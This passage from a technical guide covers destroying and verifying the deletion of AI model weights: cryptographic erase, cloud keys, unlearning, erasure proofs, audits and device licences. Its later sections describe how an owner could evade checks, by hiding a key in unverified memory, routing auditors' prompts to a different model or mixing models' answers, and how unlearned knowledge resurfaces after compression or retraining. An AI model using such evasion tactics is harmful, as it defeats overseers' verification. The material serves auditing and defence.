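*W* = *E*(wrapping key, data key)

To load the model, a server uses the wrapping key to decrypt *W*, which gives it the data key, and then uses the data key to decrypt *C*. Destroying the wrapping key leaves *C* and *W* in place, but nobody can then recover the data key from *W*, which is needed to decrypt *C*.

The layers also make mistakes possible, since an administrator may have wrapped the same data key a second time for emergency recovery. Destroying one wrapping key then achieves nothing. The owner should work in this order:

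1. Stop every program that has the data key in memory.
2. List every copy of the data key, wrapped or not, and every key that can open one.
3. Overwrite each of those keys with zeros, ones or random data, which standards call *zeroisation*.
4. Try to load the model, and confirm that it fails.

Destroying an encryption key takes less than a second, however much data it protects, which is why equipment that may fall into enemy hands relies on this method. Overwriting 1 petabyte (1,000 TB) at 2 GB per second takes 5.8 days. Fifty 20 TB hard disks overwriting themselves in parallel, at 0.25 GB per second each, would take 22 hours.

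### When NIST accepts cryptographic erase

Erasing the weights by destroying their encryption key works only if they never reached the drive unencrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft rules out this method if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. This is because when a system encrypts an existing file on a flash drive, it writes the encrypted version to new pages, and the readable version may remain in the spare cells.

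The owner also has to find and destroy every copy of the key. According to BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, the final text says that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the key, placed it in escrow or stored it outside the device. This isn't an absolute ban, since NIST's list of changes includes a clarification of when keys managed elsewhere may be acceptable. An owner can make a good case for using cryptographic erase if it controls its key server and knows where the server's backups are, but not if it once emailed a recovery key to a contractor.

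If the owner has split the key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, at least three of them must destroy their shares.

BitRaser gives 128 bits as the minimum encryption strength. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years. Attackers would look for weaknesses elsewhere, such as a predictable random number generator or a weaker cipher protecting the data key, so each layer needs to be as strong as the one below it.

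The key's location also matters. Encryption software often stores keys in an ordinary file. If that file is on a flash drive, overwriting it may leave the old key in a spare cell, which is the problem the owner was trying to avoid. A *self-encrypting drive* handles encryption in its own controller, which can reach the cells that hold the key, but the owner has to trust the manufacturer. The drive that Wei and colleagues could not assess was self-encrypting. Its erase command finished in under a second, and they had no way to check the result.

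The draft therefore suggests asking manufacturers how their drives generate keys, which areas they leave unencrypted and what happens if the cell that holds the key is faulty. In the draft's sample answer to the last question, an imaginary drive that detects such a fault tries to rewrite the cell and can still report success.

Most self-encrypting drives use an encryption method called XTS-AES, and a 2025 standard limits how much data one key should protect. Chandramouli and colleagues give a recommended limit of 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) and a compulsory limit of 256 tebibytes, and say that many drives may have to change. NIST has released a draft revision of its own guidance on XTS-AES. A 5.6 TB training checkpoint would need six keys to stay within the recommended limit. With more keys, the owner has more to track down when erasing weights, but can also destroy one checkpoint and keep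 the next.

### Erasing weights in the cloud

In the cloud, destroying the encryption key may be the only method available. The customer has no physical access to the drives and usually doesn't know which ones hold its files. The provider makes extra copies to protect against failures and moves them between machines. It also shares each drive among many customers, so it won't shred one just because a customer has retired a model. When a customer overwrites a file, the new data may go to a different drive, leaving the old data intact.

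Whether a customer can use cryptographic erase depends on how it chose to manage the encryption keys when it first uploaded the weights. If the provider manages the keys, the customer can delete the file but has to trust the provider to complete the erasure. If the customer created a separate key for the model, it can destroy that key itself. The strongest arrangement is to encrypt the weights before uploading them and never give the provider the key, but then the provider's servers can't run the model.

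Cloud key services usually wait before deleting a key, in case the customer has made a mistake. Amazon's service waits 7 to 30 days. The customer can disable the key immediately, which stops new requests to use it, but should treat the weights as recoverable until the waiting period ends. A server that has already loaded the data key may keep reading the file, so the customer should shut down its servers first.

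In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues described an IEEE guide to erasing cloud and virtual storage as under development. Until customers can cite a standard in a contract, they should ask the provider where it backs up encryption keys and how long it keeps the backups.

### What the new attacks on cryptography mean

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted weights intact, so they stay secret only as long as the encryption holds. A thief can copy the file today and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. Connolly reports that NIST's revision adds a caution about using the method for data that must stay secret for a long time, because quantum computers or other advances could make it inadequate. A series of announcements about AI and cryptography in November and December 2026 made this concern more pressing.

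Their effect depends on which kind of cipher protects the weights and which protects the data key. A *symmetric* cipher, such as AES, uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It normally encrypts the weights, and often the data key as well. A *public-key* method, such as RSA, encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private key. Some systems use a public-key method to encrypt the data key, for example so that a backup server can encrypt files that it can't read.

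None of the published results threatens weights encrypted with AES-256. The closest is from July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a shortened version of AES-128, according to *Quantum Security & PQC*, a specialist website. The attack works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and needs the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages the attacker chooses. Someone holding an old drive can't obtain even one, because the key needed to encrypt them no longer exists. AES-256 has 14 rounds. A large quantum computer could search for its key faster than an ordinary one, but would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

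Public-key wrapping is a weakness because the private key can in principle be calculated from the public key, and only the difficulty of the calculation prevents this. If someone learns to do it, a thief could recover the private key even after the owner has destroyed it, then unwrap the data key and decrypt the weights without breaking AES.

Experts expect quantum computers to break RSA eventually, and a paper of 23 November may bring that closer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the paper used AI to make the planned quantum attack on RSA more efficient. NIST had planned to deprecate RSA by 2030, a step before banning it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. On 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST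 plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The most publicised announcement concerned ML-KEM, one of the methods meant to replace RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind it. The attack is slower than existing ones for keys of the size people use, as the company told The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) and other outlets. A member of the expert panel that reviewed the work told ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short. But Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in this family of methods, according to Information Age.

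| What the cipher protects | Typical cipher | Does destroying the key still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | AES-256 | Yes |
| The data key | AES-256 | Yes |
| The data key | RSA or elliptic curves | For now, but probably not once large quantum computers exist |
| The data key | ML-KEM | Yes on present evidence, with less certainty over decades |

On 2 December, US agencies said that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. Biometric Update doesn't specify which discoveries or systems the agencies meant, so it isn't safe to assume that only public-key methods are affected.

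How much this matters depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. For a model with dangerous hacking ability, that may be only a year or so, until public models catch up. Patients' records extracted from the hospital's classifier could still do harm in forty years. When weights must stay secret for decades, the owner should destroy the key first, because that is fast, and then purge the drives. The owner should also delete every copy of a data key that was wrapped with a public-key method, since a thief who has only the AES-encrypted file would have to break AES to read it.

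### Memory, caches and failed drives

A running model is also in memory. An *accelerator*, the specialised chip that does most of the calculation, has its own memory for the weights. The 400-billion-parameter model would fill about 100 GB on each of eight accelerators. Without power, this memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes at normal temperatures, and more slowly if the chips are chilled. Wei and colleagues mention "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from memory after switching the computer off.

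Stopping a program doesn't always clear its data from an accelerator's memory, and a restart may not cut the power for long enough to do so. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that on some graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data left by another. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers, though they didn't recover a whole set of weights. The owner of the weights should still overwrite the accelerator's memory before giving up a rented or shared machine. On its own machines, switching off the power for several minutes is simpler.

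The server's ordinary drives are a greater concern because they keep their contents indefinitely. Besides the inference cache, weights can end up in a *swap file*, where a computer puts data that doesn't fit in memory, or in a *crash dump*, a copy of memory saved for engineers after a failure. A crash dump may also contain the data key. The owner should purge every drive in the server, including the small one that holds the operating system.

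Drives that leave the organisation because they failed are easier to overlook. If the 120 inference servers have eight drives each and 1% fail in a year, staff will replace about ten drives. Under a normal warranty, the failed drives go back to the supplier, and Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft counts a drive exchanged this way as out of the organisation's control. Staff can't overwrite a drive that no longer responds, or tell it to erase itself, but someone with the right equipment may still be able to read its chips.

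Encryption helps only if the drive doesn't contain everything needed to undo it. Many self-encrypting drives leave the factory with encryption on but no password set, so they decrypt their contents for anyone who repairs them. An owner should set a password from the first day and store it elsewhere. If the weights are valuable, the owner should also buy a warranty that allows it to keep failed drives, and should have those drives destroyed. The asset register should then show as many drives incinerated as failed.

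### Removing part of what a model knows

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to erase only part of what a model has learned, such as one customer's data or knowledge of how to make a toxin, and keep the rest. The reliable way is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. This is expensive, but a developer can reduce the cost by training several smaller models on separate slices of the data and retraining only the one affected.

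The cheaper way is to adjust the finished model. A common approach continues training with two aims, to keep the error low on data the model should remember and to raise it on data it should forget. The software minimises:

error on data to keep − λ × error on data to forget

where λ sets how strongly to push. The model then stops giving the unwanted answers, but this may be because it has learned to withhold them. The weights change only slightly, since larger changes would damage everything else.

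Later processing can undo such small changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% once they were compressed to four bits per weight. Compression rounds the weights, which can erase the change made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5.

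Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the information must still have been in the weights.

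Leaving the data out from the beginning works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on text after filtering out material related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that material. Filtering is useful for the next model but can't help with one that already exists.

Unlearning is therefore a reasonable way to limit what ordinary users can get out of a model they can reach only through a company's service, because they can't compress or retrain it. It is a poor substitute for erasure if a thief might obtain the weights. It also wouldn't satisfy an order like Everalbum's, and the owner would still have to erase the original file.

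### A plan for local drives, cloud storage and tape

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has checked its legal duties and decided to destroy every copy under its control. The checkpoints are on self-encrypting drives that it has used correctly since they were new. The 120 inference servers are a harder case because staff did not turn on encryption until six months after the model went live. Three copies are in the cloud, under a key that the developer created for this model.

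The backups take up about 225 TB on 13 tapes of 18 TB each. Nine tapes are encrypted, each with its own key. The other four date from before the company encrypted its backups, and they also hold the payroll records.

| Where | First action | Then | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint drives | Destroy the keys | Purge with the built-in command, and reuse | Under a second for the keys |
| Inference servers | Cut the power for several minutes | Purge every drive, and destroy any that reports an error | A few days of staff time |
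| Cloud | Shut down the servers and disable the key | Schedule the key's deletion, then delete the files and their old versions | 7 to 30 days |
| Encrypted tapes | Destroy each tape's key | Incinerate if the data must stay secret for decades | Under a second for the keys |
| Unencrypted tapes | Copy the payroll records to new tapes | Incinerate | About a week |

Destroying the inference servers' encryption keys is not a reliable way to erase the weights, because the drives' spare cells may still contain readable weights from the first six months. Erasing these servers requires the drives' built-in erase command.

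Burning the four unencrypted tapes is quicker and more certain than overwriting them, which would take about 12.5 hours each at 400 MB per second. Writing one small new file at the beginning of a tape makes it look empty, because a tape drive normally stops reading where the newest recording ends, but almost everything after that file is still there.

Automatic backups have to stop first, or the system may write another copy of the weights to tape the night before the developer destroys the keys. If a backup tape contains a copy of the key server, someone could restore it, recover the checkpoint keys and read every drive that hasn't yet been purged. The developer should therefore list backups of the key server among the key copies and destroy them, or the key that decrypts them, on the same day as the other copies.

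Before the irreversible steps, the developer should leave the cloud key disabled for a week as a last trial outage. Staff should record each drive's and tape's serial number, the method used and any errors as they go, because nobody can reconstruct that list after incineration.

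## Proving that the weights are gone

Once the drives are in the furnace, the owner may have to convince a regulator, a customer or a court that the model is gone. That could mean any of three things:

- This device no longer holds the weights.
- The owner has erased every copy it knows about.
- No copy exists anywhere.

The evidence for erasure gets weaker as the claim gets broader. An inspector can test a device, but must rely largely on the owner's records to confirm that the owner has erased every known copy. Inspecting devices can't prove that no copy exists, because one could be on a device that nobody has inspected.

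### Certificates and spot checks

The usual evidence for a single device is a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft lists what it should record, including the serial number, the erasure method, the tool version, how staff checked the result, and the name and signature of whoever checked it. For a drive that held weights, the owner should add the model's hash and the drive's inventory entry so that an auditor can tell which model was on it.

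The draft distinguishes *verification*, which means confirming that the erasure process finished without errors, from *validation*, which means deciding whether it made the data unrecoverable. Some erasures would pass verification but should fail validation. For example, a shredder can work normally but produce pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows, or a program can overwrite a flash drive without errors but miss the spare cells.

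The draft requires staff to read back a sample of the drive only if their organisation does. For valuable weights, reading a sample is worth the few minutes it takes, because it catches the worst failures. One of the flash drives in the 2011 tests reported success but had erased nothing, and reading almost any block would have revealed this.

If a fraction *f* of the blocks survives, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is:

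(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of a disk still holds leftover data, then as a rule of thumb, 3/*f* random checks give about a 95% chance of finding some of it. When *f* is 0.1%, that means 3,000 checks. On a 20 TB disk, 0.1% is 20 GB, which is enough for a complete small model. An 8-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter takes up only 4 GB, so staff would need 15,000 checks to have the same chance of finding it. A hard disk can do that many in a few minutes.

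After an overwrite, staff compare each block with the pattern they wrote. After a cryptographic erase, every block looks random, so staff should copy a few thousand blocks before the erase and confirm afterwards that those blocks read differently. This shows that the drive no longer uses the old key, but somebody may still have a copy of that key.

Repeating these checks won't find data in a flash drive's spare cells, because the computer can't read those cells. Reading every physical block would be the most reliable check, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) rules it out for routine use because of the time and cost. A laboratory check of one erased drive of each type is a reasonable compromise.

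### Proofs of secure erasure

A spot check assumes that the device reports its contents honestly. An owner who wants to keep a model could alter the device's software so that it returns zeros and hides the weights. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a way round this for small embedded devices, called a *proof of secure erasure*. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the proof, fills the device so completely with other data that it has no room for anything else:

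1. The verifier finds out how much memory the device has.
2. The verifier generates that much random data and sends it.
3. The device writes the data over everything except a small built-in program.
4. The program calculates a short code from all the data, using the last bits to arrive as a key, and returns the code.
5. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results.

The key comes last so that the device has to store everything. If the key came first, the device could process each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps *k* bits of something else has no room for *k* of the random bits and must guess them, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰, and even a small model has billions of bits. The device could also send all the data back, as *Secure Memory Erasure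 in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes, but that would double the traffic.

The proof assumes that the verifier knows the device's true capacity and that the device gets no outside help. A hidden memory chip or a connection to another computer would let the device store the random data elsewhere. Flash drives violate the first assumption because their spare cells add capacity that the verifier can't fill.

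The proof also has a different purpose from NIST's methods. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that researchers developed these proofs to clear malware, so they aren't designed to defeat forensic recovery. Purging is, but the verifier has to trust the owner to do it. A verifier who distrusts the owner and expects the drive to be sold needs both the proof and purging.

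Later versions remove some of the original's limitations. The most useful one for AI hardware is in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). Its verifier times each answer so that the device can't get help from a distant computer.

| Version | Improvement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The original proof | The verifier must send as much data as the device can hold |
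| 2011 | The device generates the data itself from a short random number | The time needed grows with the square of the memory |
| 2014 | The time grows only slightly faster than the memory | It proves the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory |
| 2024 | The device no longer has to be isolated | It proves the erasure of most of the memory, such as 90% in one example |

A method whose running time grows with the square of the memory is impractical for AI servers. If it took one second for 100 kilobytes, it would take about 3 million years for 1 TB. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven of these proofs on three small devices, none with more than 440 kilobytes of memory. The proofs could take several seconds on the slower devices, and no version was best in every setting.

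### The cost on AI servers

The engineering company Amodo Design has started to adapt the method to AI servers. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, estimates that sending 500 TB of random data to a rack of servers would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. The company therefore used Bursuc and colleagues' approach, in which the server fills its own memory with *labels*. Each label is a hash of its position and some earlier labels:

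*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ))

*H* is the hash function, ‖ joins the pieces together, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the positions of the earlier labels. The verifier then asks for labels at random positions and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A cheating server could discard some labels and recalculate them when asked, so recalculating a label has to take longer than the time allowed. The processor in the test could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and recalculating a label took at least 65,536 hashes.

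If the server keeps weights in place of a fraction *f* of the labels, the probability that none of *n* requests hits a missing label is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, as with spot checks. Suppose the owner of the 400-billion-parameter model hides the smallest version, which takes up 200 GB, on a server with 15 TB of storage. The weights would displace 1.3% of the labels, and the chance that 350 requests all miss the displaced labels would be less than 1%.

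The company estimates from its tests that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 TB of flash drives as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because flash drives can't sustain their advertised speed. A test drive rated at 4,000 MB per second averaged about 170 when the company filled it completely.

The verifier also has to wipe every connected machine at once, or the owner can move the weights from one to another before the test. Measuring response times may not be enough to prevent this. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a server takes roughly 0.1 microseconds to read from its own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to read from a neighbouring server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe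 on the network can detect the difference. Until someone shows that it can, unplugging the cables between machines is safer.

The test always leaves some memory unchecked, because the program that answers the verifier has to run somewhere. samdorey hopes to keep this below 1 GiB, too little for a large model. But a 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so a server could pass the test while still holding the key to an encrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

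All this would be excessive for most retirements. It makes sense if the verifier has good reason to suspect the owner, for example when a regulator orders a company to erase its most valuable model.

### Showing that every known copy is gone

The inventory for the 400-billion-parameter model lists 215 copies, and the auditor needs evidence for each one. For a drive or tape that the owner destroyed, the best evidence is a witness from outside the organisation. The witness should read the serial number from the device rather than from a label, which anyone can move, then compare it with the inventory and stay with the device until it is in the furnace. This prevents a swap, but the witness can't know whether someone copied the drive earlier.

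If the owner erased a copy by destroying its encryption key, the main evidence is the key management system's log. It should show when the system created and destroyed the key, and every time anyone exported or wrapped it. The log can be fairly convincing if the system created the key inside a security chip that never releases keys. If an administrator exported the key even once, the auditor has to trace that copy of the key too.

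An administrator could also edit the log. To make this detectable, the system can include in each entry a hash of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash. If an outsider receives the latest hash every week, the owner can't rewrite earlier weeks without the outsider noticing. But the log contains only what the system recorded, so it can't show whether someone photographed a key.

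*Attestation* lets a verifier rely on a chip's signature instead of the owner's word. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a report of what the machine has loaded. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, treats erasure as a software update in which every new byte is zero, so a proof of the update is also a proof of erasure. In *PURE*, De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2019) used attestation to obtain such proofs from simple embedded devices.

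The report is only as trustworthy as the chip and everyone who helped make it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to check AI agreements warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. This matters less when a regulator is dealing with an ordinary company, which would find it hard to forge a chip maker's signature. Even a genuine report covers only one machine at one moment, and the owner may have copied the weights from it earlier.

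An outside auditor has to bring all this evidence together and should check every entry in the inventory rather than a sample. If the owner failed to erase 5 of the 215 copies, an auditor who examines 30 entries at random has a 47% chance of missing all five. Reading all 215 certificates takes only a day or two.

The auditor should also start from the equipment and work back to the inventory. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in their draft that if an organisation loses track of drives before erasure, its certificates show that it erased particular drives, but not that it erased them all. If purchase records show that the company bought 960 drives for its inference servers, the auditor should be able to account for all 960, including those that failed. The auditor should also run a separate search for copies of the weights and compare the results with the owner's to estimate how many copies both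 have missed.

The evidence is weakest for copies held by other organisations. Unless the contract lets the auditor inspect a partner's servers, the auditor may have only the partner's signed statement. A sworn statement, which the FTC accepted from Everalbum, is better than an email because the person who signs it risks prosecution for lying.

### Why nobody can show that no copy exists

An owner can erase every copy and still be unable to prove it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiably deleting weights "an unsolved problem". Training alone leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints. Even tamper-proof logs kept from the first day would not prove that every copy is gone, according to Barnett, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. This would be much easier for the developer, which has the machines in its own building,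 than for an outsider.

A search can make a hidden copy less likely. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that one exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

A second search would reduce it to about 4%, but only if the two searches were independent. Searching the same buildings again adds little if the copy is on a drive in somebody's attic.

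### Testing whether a service still runs the model

An outsider who suspects that a company is still using a retired model can test the company's service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects two sets of answers, and measures how similar they are:

*D* = *S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − 2 × *S*(A, B)

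*S*(A, A) is the average similarity between answers within set A, and *S*(A, B) is the average similarity between answers in A and answers in B. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the test can measure similarity by comparing two answers position by position. If the average within each set is 0.40 and the average between them is 0.31, *D* is 0.18. If one model wrote both sets, *D* should be close to zero.

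*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among them using the trusted copy's probabilities. If the same model produced them all, every rank is equally likely. Answers from a different model tend to fall near one end of the ranking too often.

The owner of a retired model may have destroyed the trusted copy, so the auditor should collect several thousand answers to a fixed set of prompts before the shutdown. The similarity test needs only these answers. Alternatively, the auditor can check that every answer comes from the replacement model. *KBF* (2026) describes such a test, which compares a suspect service with the developer's official one. In an experiment on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

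A company that expects a test can make the retired model harder to detect. It could recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the new model, or it could mix the two models' answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies mixing as the difficult case, because a provider can save money while leaving most answers unchanged. If 1% of requests go to the retired model, 300 test requests have a 5% chance of never reaching it, and even if a few do, their answers are hard to recognise among hundreds from the new model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that tests based only on outputs are often not very robust. Such tests are good for finding a server that the owner forgot to update, but they can't detect a copy that someone runs in private.

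### Checking an international agreement

Governments might agree to destroy a model that they all consider too dangerous. Each would want proof that the others had complied, but a state can hide copies of the weights much more easily than a company can. Most of the recent proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on monitoring chips instead of searching for files, since weights are harmless until someone runs them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes limiting the scale of AI training and having inspectors track AI chips and check how states use them.

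Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals. None of the measures they list tests whether weights have been deleted. The measures are meant to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would become impractical first as the computing needed for a violation falls.

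An agreement to destroy a model is hard to verify because running a model takes so little hardware. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 leading chips, but eight such chips could run a 400-billion-parameter model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 of them could run 12,500 copies of the model.

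Monitoring works better in data centres that a state has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which equipment at the boundary of a group of AI servers hashes all traffic in and out. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must produce the prompts and answers behind each one. A separate facility reruns the work and checks that the hash matches. After enough matches, the inspectors can be confident that the servers had no time left for hidden work, such as running the banned model.

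Cankaya argues that random checks are effective against states that want to stay in the agreement, because such a state has to avoid detection at every check. However, checks on declared data centres can't reveal a copy of the weights kept at an undeclared site.

Arms control offers some experience with inspections. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But inspectors there can count missiles and weigh uranium, which can't be copied in an hour as model weights can. Barnett concludes that it would be much cheaper to avoid training a dangerous model. If a state has already trained one, its rivals should monitor its computers and assume that a copy may survive, regardless of what the state promises to delete.

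### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics allows a stronger proof in principle. In *certified deletion*, a sender encrypts data using the states of particles such as photons. A recipient who has the key can measure the particles to read the data. Measuring them in a different way destroys the information needed for decryption and produces a certificate that the sender can check. The recipient can't do both, even by trying to copy the particles first, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Once the recipient has produced a valid certificate, even someone who later obtains the key can't read the data.

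Quantum certified deletion can't help with weights that already exist as ordinary files, because someone could have copied them before the process began. It wouldn't help much with future models either. Storing quantum states for years is beyond current technology, and today's hardware needs the weights as ordinary numbers to run the model, so they can be copied once they are decrypted for use.

### What an auditor should ask for

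| Item | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate for every device | Who erased it, how and when | Whether someone copied the weights earlier |
| A laboratory report on one erased drive of each type | The method reaches the spare cells on that type | Whether it worked on every drive |
| A witness's record of destruction | That particular drive no longer exists | Earlier copies |
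| A proof of secure erasure | The memory that the verifier filled held almost nothing else at that moment | Spare cells, and a key small enough to fit in the remainder |
| The key log, and a failed attempt to load the model | The owner's system can no longer decrypt the weights | Keys that someone copied outside the system |
| The inventory, and the results of a separate search | How thoroughly people looked, and roughly how many copies they missed | Places that neither search covered |
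| Purchase and disposal records | Whether any drives are unaccounted for | Copies sent over a network |
| Signed statements from partners | Who is responsible if a copy turns up | Whether the partner erased it |
| An output test on the current service | The retired model isn't answering most requests | Occasional or private use |

The auditor should state which of the three claims the evidence supports. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the report might read: "We examined evidence of erasure for all 212 known copies under the company's control. One partner and two evaluators have stated in writing that they erased their copies, but we could not check this. Two separate searches suggest that about five other copies may exist. We cannot rule out copies elsewhere." If a report states only that "the model has been deleted," the reader should ask for the inventory.

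## Copies the owner no longer controls

The owner of the 400-billion-parameter model could not check three of its 215 copies, because a partner and two evaluators held them. An owner's options for an outside copy depend on who has it. A partner has signed a contract, and a device in the field may still accept commands. A stranger who downloaded the weights may never have dealt with the owner.

### Partners and customers under contract

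A partner can promise in advance to delete the weights, but the two sides may later disagree about what "delete the model" covers. A good clause names fine-tuned and compressed versions, adapters, backups, subcontractors' copies, and any saved outputs that could train another model. It also lists the events that trigger deletion, such as the end of the contract or the partner's insolvency, and sets a deadline. After deletion, the partner sends a certificate signed by a named officer. Because the certificate is the partner's own account, the owner should also negotiate a right to inspect.

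A partner that secretly keeps a copy pays for it only if the owner finds out. If the copy is worth *G* to the partner, the agreed damages are *P* and the chance of detection is *d*, keeping it is a bad bet when:

*d* × *P* > *G*

Suppose the copy is worth £2 million. With damages of £5 million, the owner needs a chance of detection above 40%. If the chance is only 5%, the damages have to exceed £40 million, but many courts refuse to enforce a sum far above the owner's likely loss. Improving detection is therefore usually more useful than raising the penalty.

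One way to improve it is to give each partner a slightly different copy. The owner picks *N* weights at secret positions and moves each one up or down by a tiny amount, δ, in a pattern unique to that partner. If a copy turns up later, the owner calculates:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the original weight, *w*′ᵢ is the weight in the suspect copy, and *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the partner's pattern. The score is about δ for the partner that received the copy and about zero for the others. Suppose someone has fine-tuned the copy, shifting each weight at random by typically ten times δ. Averaging over 10,000 positions makes that noise a hundred times smaller, so the score is still ten times the noise. The owner needs to keep only the patterns and the 10,000 original values, about 20 kilobytes, so the method works even after the owner has destroyed the model. Two partners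 who compared their copies could find the marks and remove them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarked weights as one way to identify modified copies, and at least one company has used a watermark. In January 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the leaked copy was watermarked.

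An accused partner might claim that the owner's model was derived from the partner's. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a test that identifies which of two related models is the parent by using other models in the family as references. In an experiment that compressed only the suspected descendant to eight bits per weight, the test identified the parent correctly in 794 of 800 trials with one reference model and in all 65 trials with every available one. But the test needs the suspected model's weights, which a partner running the model privately is unlikely to hand over without a court order.

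### Switching off devices in the field

The maker of a device that contains a complete model can try to stop the model in several ways:

| Method | How it works | A device that never reconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling command | The maker sends a signed order to stop | Keeps running |
| Software update | New software erases the weights | Keeps running the old version |
| Expiring licence | The device stops unless the maker renews its permission | Stops on the expiry date |

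Suppose a maker retires the model in 10,000 security cameras, and 3% of them never reconnect. A shutdown command or an update would not reach those 300 cameras, so they would keep running the model indefinitely. If the cameras need a new licence every 30 days, all 10,000 should stop within a month.

The licence can be a file that contains the device's serial number and an expiry date, signed with the maker's private key. Before loading the model, the device checks the signature and the date. A user could set the clock back, so the device should also count its hours of use. It should keep the count in a security chip, where restoring an old backup can't reset it. The weights need to be encrypted with a key that the chip releases only under a valid licence. Otherwise the user can copy the weights to a computer that doesn't check licences.

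An expiring licence can also stop devices that should be working. If each device renews its 30-day licence daily, it always has at least 29 days left when the maker's server fails, which is long enough to repair the server. A medical scanner or a vehicle should warn its users well before the licence expires, finish any task in progress, and then switch to a safe mode that doesn't need the model.

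The disabling command is dangerous in the wrong hands, since anyone who steals the signing key can switch off every device at once. A careless employee could do the same by mistake. The maker should therefore:

- require signatures from two people who keep their keys in different places
- name particular devices in each command, and number the commands so that nobody can reuse an old one
- send the command to 1% of the devices first, and wait a day
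- use a separate key for software updates, so that a thief who can stop the devices can't also take them over.

None of these measures works on a device that has no licence check and never reconnects. The maker can only ask the user to return or destroy the device, perhaps in exchange for a discount on a new one. Armed forces face a harder problem when an enemy captures their equipment.

### How Moxie came back

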